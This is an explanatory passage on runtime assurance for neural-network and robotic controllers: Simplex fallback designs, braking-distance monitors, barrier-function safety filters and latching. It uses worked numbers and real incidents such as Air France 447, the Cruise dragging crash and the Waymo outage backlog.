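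The method succeeded for all five new obstacles across four simulated tasks, while retraining from scratch failed in most cases. The repaired controllers earned 16.2 percent less reward on average than the originals. The program relies on a separate perception system to detect and locate the obstacle. A repair takes tens of seconds on average, so a robot moving at one metre per second could reach the crate before the repair is finished.

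## Monitors and fallback controllers

Engineers can also leave a learned controller unproven and pair it with a simpler system that takes over before the robot reaches a state it can't recover from. This approach, called runtime assurance, needs a proof only for the simpler system.

### Guarding a complex program with a simple one

The best-known fallback design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one to combine the features of the first with the safety of the second.

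The same idea works for sorting a list. Suppose a fast new sorting program may contain errors. A short check tests whether its output has the same numbers as the original list, in ascending order. If the check fails or the program takes too long, the computer sorts the original list with bubble sort, which is slow but proven correct, so the final list is always right.

A car can't wait to see the result of an action before rejecting it, so its monitor has to look ahead. The main controller proposes an action, and the runtime monitor predicts the state the action would lead to. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule for one step, which in words is:

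If the predicted next state is in the safe set, use the main controller's action. Otherwise, use the fallback controller's action.

The safe set here is the recoverable set, meaning the states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe from then on.

The main controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

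The safety argument does not depend on how the main controller works, so developers can retrain a network without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues still warn that runtime assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in the main controller.

### The last moment to brake

A car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The recoverable set therefore has to exclude many states in which nothing has gone wrong.

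The braking distance is v²/(2a), as in the yellow-light example. At a speed v of 20 m/s and a deceleration a of 5 m/s², that is 40 metres. If half a second passes between the measurement and full braking, the car covers another 10 metres, so the monitor must act before the gap falls to 50 metres.

| Speed | Available braking | Stopping distance | Distance in 0.5 s | Monitor must act by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
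| 10 m/s | 5 m/s² | 10 m | 5 m | 15 m |
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 40 m | 10 m | 50 m |
| 20 m/s | 2.5 m/s² (wet road) | 80 m | 10 m | 90 m |
| 30 m/s | 5 m/s² | 90 m | 15 m | 105 m |

These figures assume a stationary obstacle and a constant speed during the half second. If the main controller might be accelerating at 3 m/s² during that time, the distance increases from 50 metres to about 57.

If the monitor acts d metres too late, the car hits the obstacle at a speed of √(2ad), where a is the braking deceleration. At 5 m/s², the impact speed is 1 m/s for a delay of 10 centimetres, 3.2 m/s for one metre and 7.1 m/s for five metres. Impact speed is a continuous function of d but has no Lipschitz constant, because its slope grows without limit as d approaches zero.

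A monitor can also take over earlier than necessary. One designed for a wet road takes over at 90 metres even on a dry road, where 50 would be enough. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues reduce this excess margin for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. They calculate a separate recoverable set for each narrow range of bends. While the robot drives, the monitor allows only the states that belong to every set for the bends ahead. This leaves the main controller more room than a single set that has to be safe for every possible bend.

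Most systems have no formula as simple as the car's. Designers can calculate the recoverable set in advance on a grid, but with 100 values per measurement, two measurements give 10,000 grid points and six give a trillion. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback controller from the current state and check that it reaches safety. This avoids the grid, but Hobbs and colleagues note that longer predictions can be more sensitive to noise.

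A neural network can also learn to estimate the set of states from which failure is inevitable under the worst disturbances. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, and report that the resulting safety filter, with more than 16,000 input values, avoided collisions on a physical model car. But a learned monitor has errors of its own. During training, Feng and colleagues penalise wrongly calling a state safe more heavily than wrongly calling it unsafe, which makes the first error less likely but does not rule it out.

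### Changing the action as little as necessary

A safety filter based on a control barrier function changes the main controller's action only as much as safety requires, whereas a hard switch replaces the action completely. The barrier function h is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it. For the car, h can be the spare distance, which is the gap to the obstacle minus the stopping distance.

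The filter allows h to shrink by at most γ·h per second, where γ is a number that the designers choose. The less spare distance remains, the more slowly it may shrink, so in theory it never falls below zero. If the car brakes at u, its spare distance shrinks at a rate of v(1 − u/a), so the filter requires

u ≥ a(1 − γh/v)

If the main controller already brakes this hard, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise, it raises the braking to this minimum. The table compares the filter with a hard switch at 20 metres per second, leaving out the reaction time.

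| Gap | Spare distance | Braking with a hard switch | Minimum braking, γ = 1 | Minimum braking, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 m | 0 | 2.5 m/s² | 3.8 m/s² |
| 45 m | 5 m | 0 | 3.8 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

The filter raises the minimum braking gradually as the spare distance shrinks, instead of all at once, and a more gradual rise has to start earlier. With γ = 1, an error of 0.4 metres in the measured gap changes the minimum braking by only 0.1 m/s². With γ = 20, the filter does not intervene until the last metre of spare distance, and the same error can change the braking by 2 m/s².

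When a controller has several actions to adjust, such as steering and braking, the usual filter chooses the permitted combination with the smallest squared distance from the proposed one. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that filters with a fixed, hand-tuned γ are often too cautious. It trains the controller and the filter's settings together and builds the correction into the network. The resulting controller's output can still jump, because two corrections may be equally close to the action the network first proposed.

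Jäger and colleagues prefer hard switching for small onboard computers. They point out that a filter's search may take too long or find no permitted action, and that small fluctuations near the boundary can switch the constraint on and off rapidly. They also reject blending the two controllers' commands, partly because conflicting commands can cancel out, as when one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right. Their objections to filters seem strongest for complicated systems. For the car, the filter is a one-line formula and its correction starts from zero, so with a moderate γ it should brake more smoothly than a switch.

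### Handing control back

After a hard switch, the system needs a rule for returning control to the main controller. Suppose the monitor takes over at 20 metres per second with a gap of 49.9 metres, and the brakes respond at once instead of taking the full half second. A tenth of a second later, the car is travelling at 19.5 metres per second with a gap of 47.9 metres, and the monitor requires only 47.8. If the monitor returned control at that point, the main controller could accelerate and trigger it again.

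A latched monitor prevents this by keeping the fallback controller active, either permanently or until a specified release condition is met. Shahna and Mattila (2025), in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, tested a permanent latch on a 6,000-kilogram wheeled robot. Neural networks controlled the speed of the wheels on each side. If the speed error exceeded a limit that settled at 0.02 metres per second, a less accurate but more robust controller took over for the rest of the run. Exceeding a second, wider limit would shut the robot down.

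In one run, the researchers raised the motor commands 15 percent above the requested values. The error crossed the first limit, and the fallback controller took over and kept the robot on its S-shaped path. The left wheels were moving at only about 0.15 metres per second, so the test did not show how the design would perform at speeds where stopping takes longer. The monitor reacts to errors after they happen and does not calculate whether the robot can still recover.

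A permanent latch can't chatter, but one false alarm disables the main controller for the rest of the run. Jäger and colleagues use hysteresis instead. Their monitor looks for a fallback controller that could recover from the state the proposed action would lead to. If it finds one, it allows the action and stores that controller. Otherwise, it activates the one stored at the previous step. Control returns to the main controller only when the robot is well inside a smaller core region around the path.

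They report that this kept their robot safe when they injected faults and when its main controller was a network trained by behavioural cloning. The monitor took at most 4.13 milliseconds to decide, less than a tenth of the time between control steps. The proof covers only the modelled motion, so they used a more realistic simulator to find how far ahead the monitor has to predict.

### Safety nets for collision avoidance

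The ACAS Xu networks imitate large tables of collision-avoidance advisories, and researchers have proposed using parts of the original table as the fallback. Boniol and colleagues describe these "safety nets", which return the table's exact advisory in regions where a network is unreliable, but object that they make the whole system larger and more complex.

This monitor's task is easier than the car monitor's in one respect, because the table is finite and designers can compare the network with every entry in advance and list the disagreements. This comparison covers every input only if the system rounds its measurements to the table's grid before they reach the network. Otherwise, the network could give a different advisory between two grid points where it agrees with the table. The safety net also reproduces any mistakes in the table.

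### Errors in the monitor

Every monitor adds its own decision boundary. With a hard switch at 50 metres, the car follows the main controller at 50.1 metres and brakes fully at 49.9. Engineers know where this boundary is, unlike those inside a network, so they can test both sides of it and choose which way to err. Buridan's principle still applies to the monitor, which has to decide by a deadline.

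If the measured gap may be 2 metres too long and the measured speed 0.5 metres per second too low, the monitor has to act at about 54 metres instead of 50. A larger error can stop the monitor from acting at all, for example if the gap comes from the same camera network that misses the lorry in the snow. A separate radar would help, provided that its failures have different causes.

Some monitors check whether the system is still within its operational domain. The National Academies suggest collecting examples that surround the domain and training a classifier to recognise when the system leaves it. Such a classifier has the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms as other detectors of unfamiliar inputs, so its boundary is much less certain than one based on distance to an obstacle.

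False alarms can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose the main controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and the monitor raises a false alarm once in 100. Then 100 of every 101 interventions are unnecessary, and each sudden stop may cause a rear-end collision. Uber introduced its braking delay in Tempe out of the same concern about false alarms.

A milder response can reduce both risks. The National Academies suggest that a car should slow down and move closer when it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. Slowing from 20 to 10 metres per second cuts the distance at which the monitor must act from 50 metres to 15 and gives the camera more time to identify the object.

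### Air France Flight 447

Some systems use people as the fallback controller. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. Ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed probes. The readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode without automatic stall protection, the kind that had pitched Qantas Flight 72 down eight months earlier.

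The French investigation agency BEA found in its 2012 final report that the event completely surprised the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

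The stall warning also had a speed threshold. Its software treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again.

The monitor correctly detected that the autopilot no longer had reliable speed data. But the pilots had lost the same data, and they had to take over at night without preparation. The aircraft was in level cruise and still easily recoverable when the autopilot disconnected. The design relied on the crew to recognise the problem and apply the right procedure within seconds, and nobody had proved that they would.

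### The Cruise crash

An automatic fallback can also be wrong for the situation. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the California DMV's order suspending the company's driverless permits.

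Pulling over after a minor crash is normally sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. Cruise told NHTSA in its November 2023 recall report that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. The recall covered 950 vehicles.

The car had two fallback actions, staying put and pulling over, and each was dangerous in situations that called for the other. The software chose between them based on its interpretation of the crash, which was wrong. Driving away is unsafe when a person is under the car, but the software had no correct record of where she was.

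### The San Francisco power outage

Stopping can be safe for one car but cause problems when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power outage disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Robotaxis stopped in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026).

The explanation comes from Waymo, not from an official investigation. The company said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to proceed. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting too long for an answer.

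If 800 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, seven people can just about keep up. If every car sends a request every five minutes, the company needs 80 people. The fallback included remote help, which had been available when cars needed it one at a time. An outage affects the whole fleet at once, so testing one car at one dark junction would not have exposed the shortage.

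### Where there is no safe state in reach

Runtime assurance works best when the system has a safe state that the fallback controller can reach from every state the monitor allows. For a delivery robot on a wide pavement, the safe state is usually standing still. The car in the braking example can stop too, but stopping is not safe on a railway crossing or in a fast lane just after a bend. The monitor therefore has to check where the car will stop as well as whether it can stop in time.

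Hobbs and colleagues describe safe states for vehicles that can't just stop. A fixed-wing aircraft can fly in circles, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that keeps it clear of other objects. But the aircraft has to land once its fuel runs low. Close to the runway, there may be only seconds to choose between landing and climbing away, and the aircraft needs enough height, speed and engine power to climb away.

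The fallback controller must also keep working under the conditions that made the main one fail. It needs its own trustworthy measurements and enough braking, thrust or steering to complete the recovery. If it depends on people, they need time to understand the situation, and enough of them must be available when many systems fail at once.

Some systems have no state in which they can safely wait. Switching off a ventilator can kill the patient, and a surgical robot that stops halfway through a cut may leave a bleeding vessel open. An electricity grid has to match supply and demand continuously, so its controller can't pause while an operator investigates. In these cases, the fallback controller has to do a simpler version of the whole job for as long as necessary.

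Medical advice is harder still to monitor, because there may be no measurement that reveals the danger in time. When MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline for cholera, a monitor would have had no distance or speed to check. It could have caught the error only if it contained the medical knowledge that MYCIN lacked.
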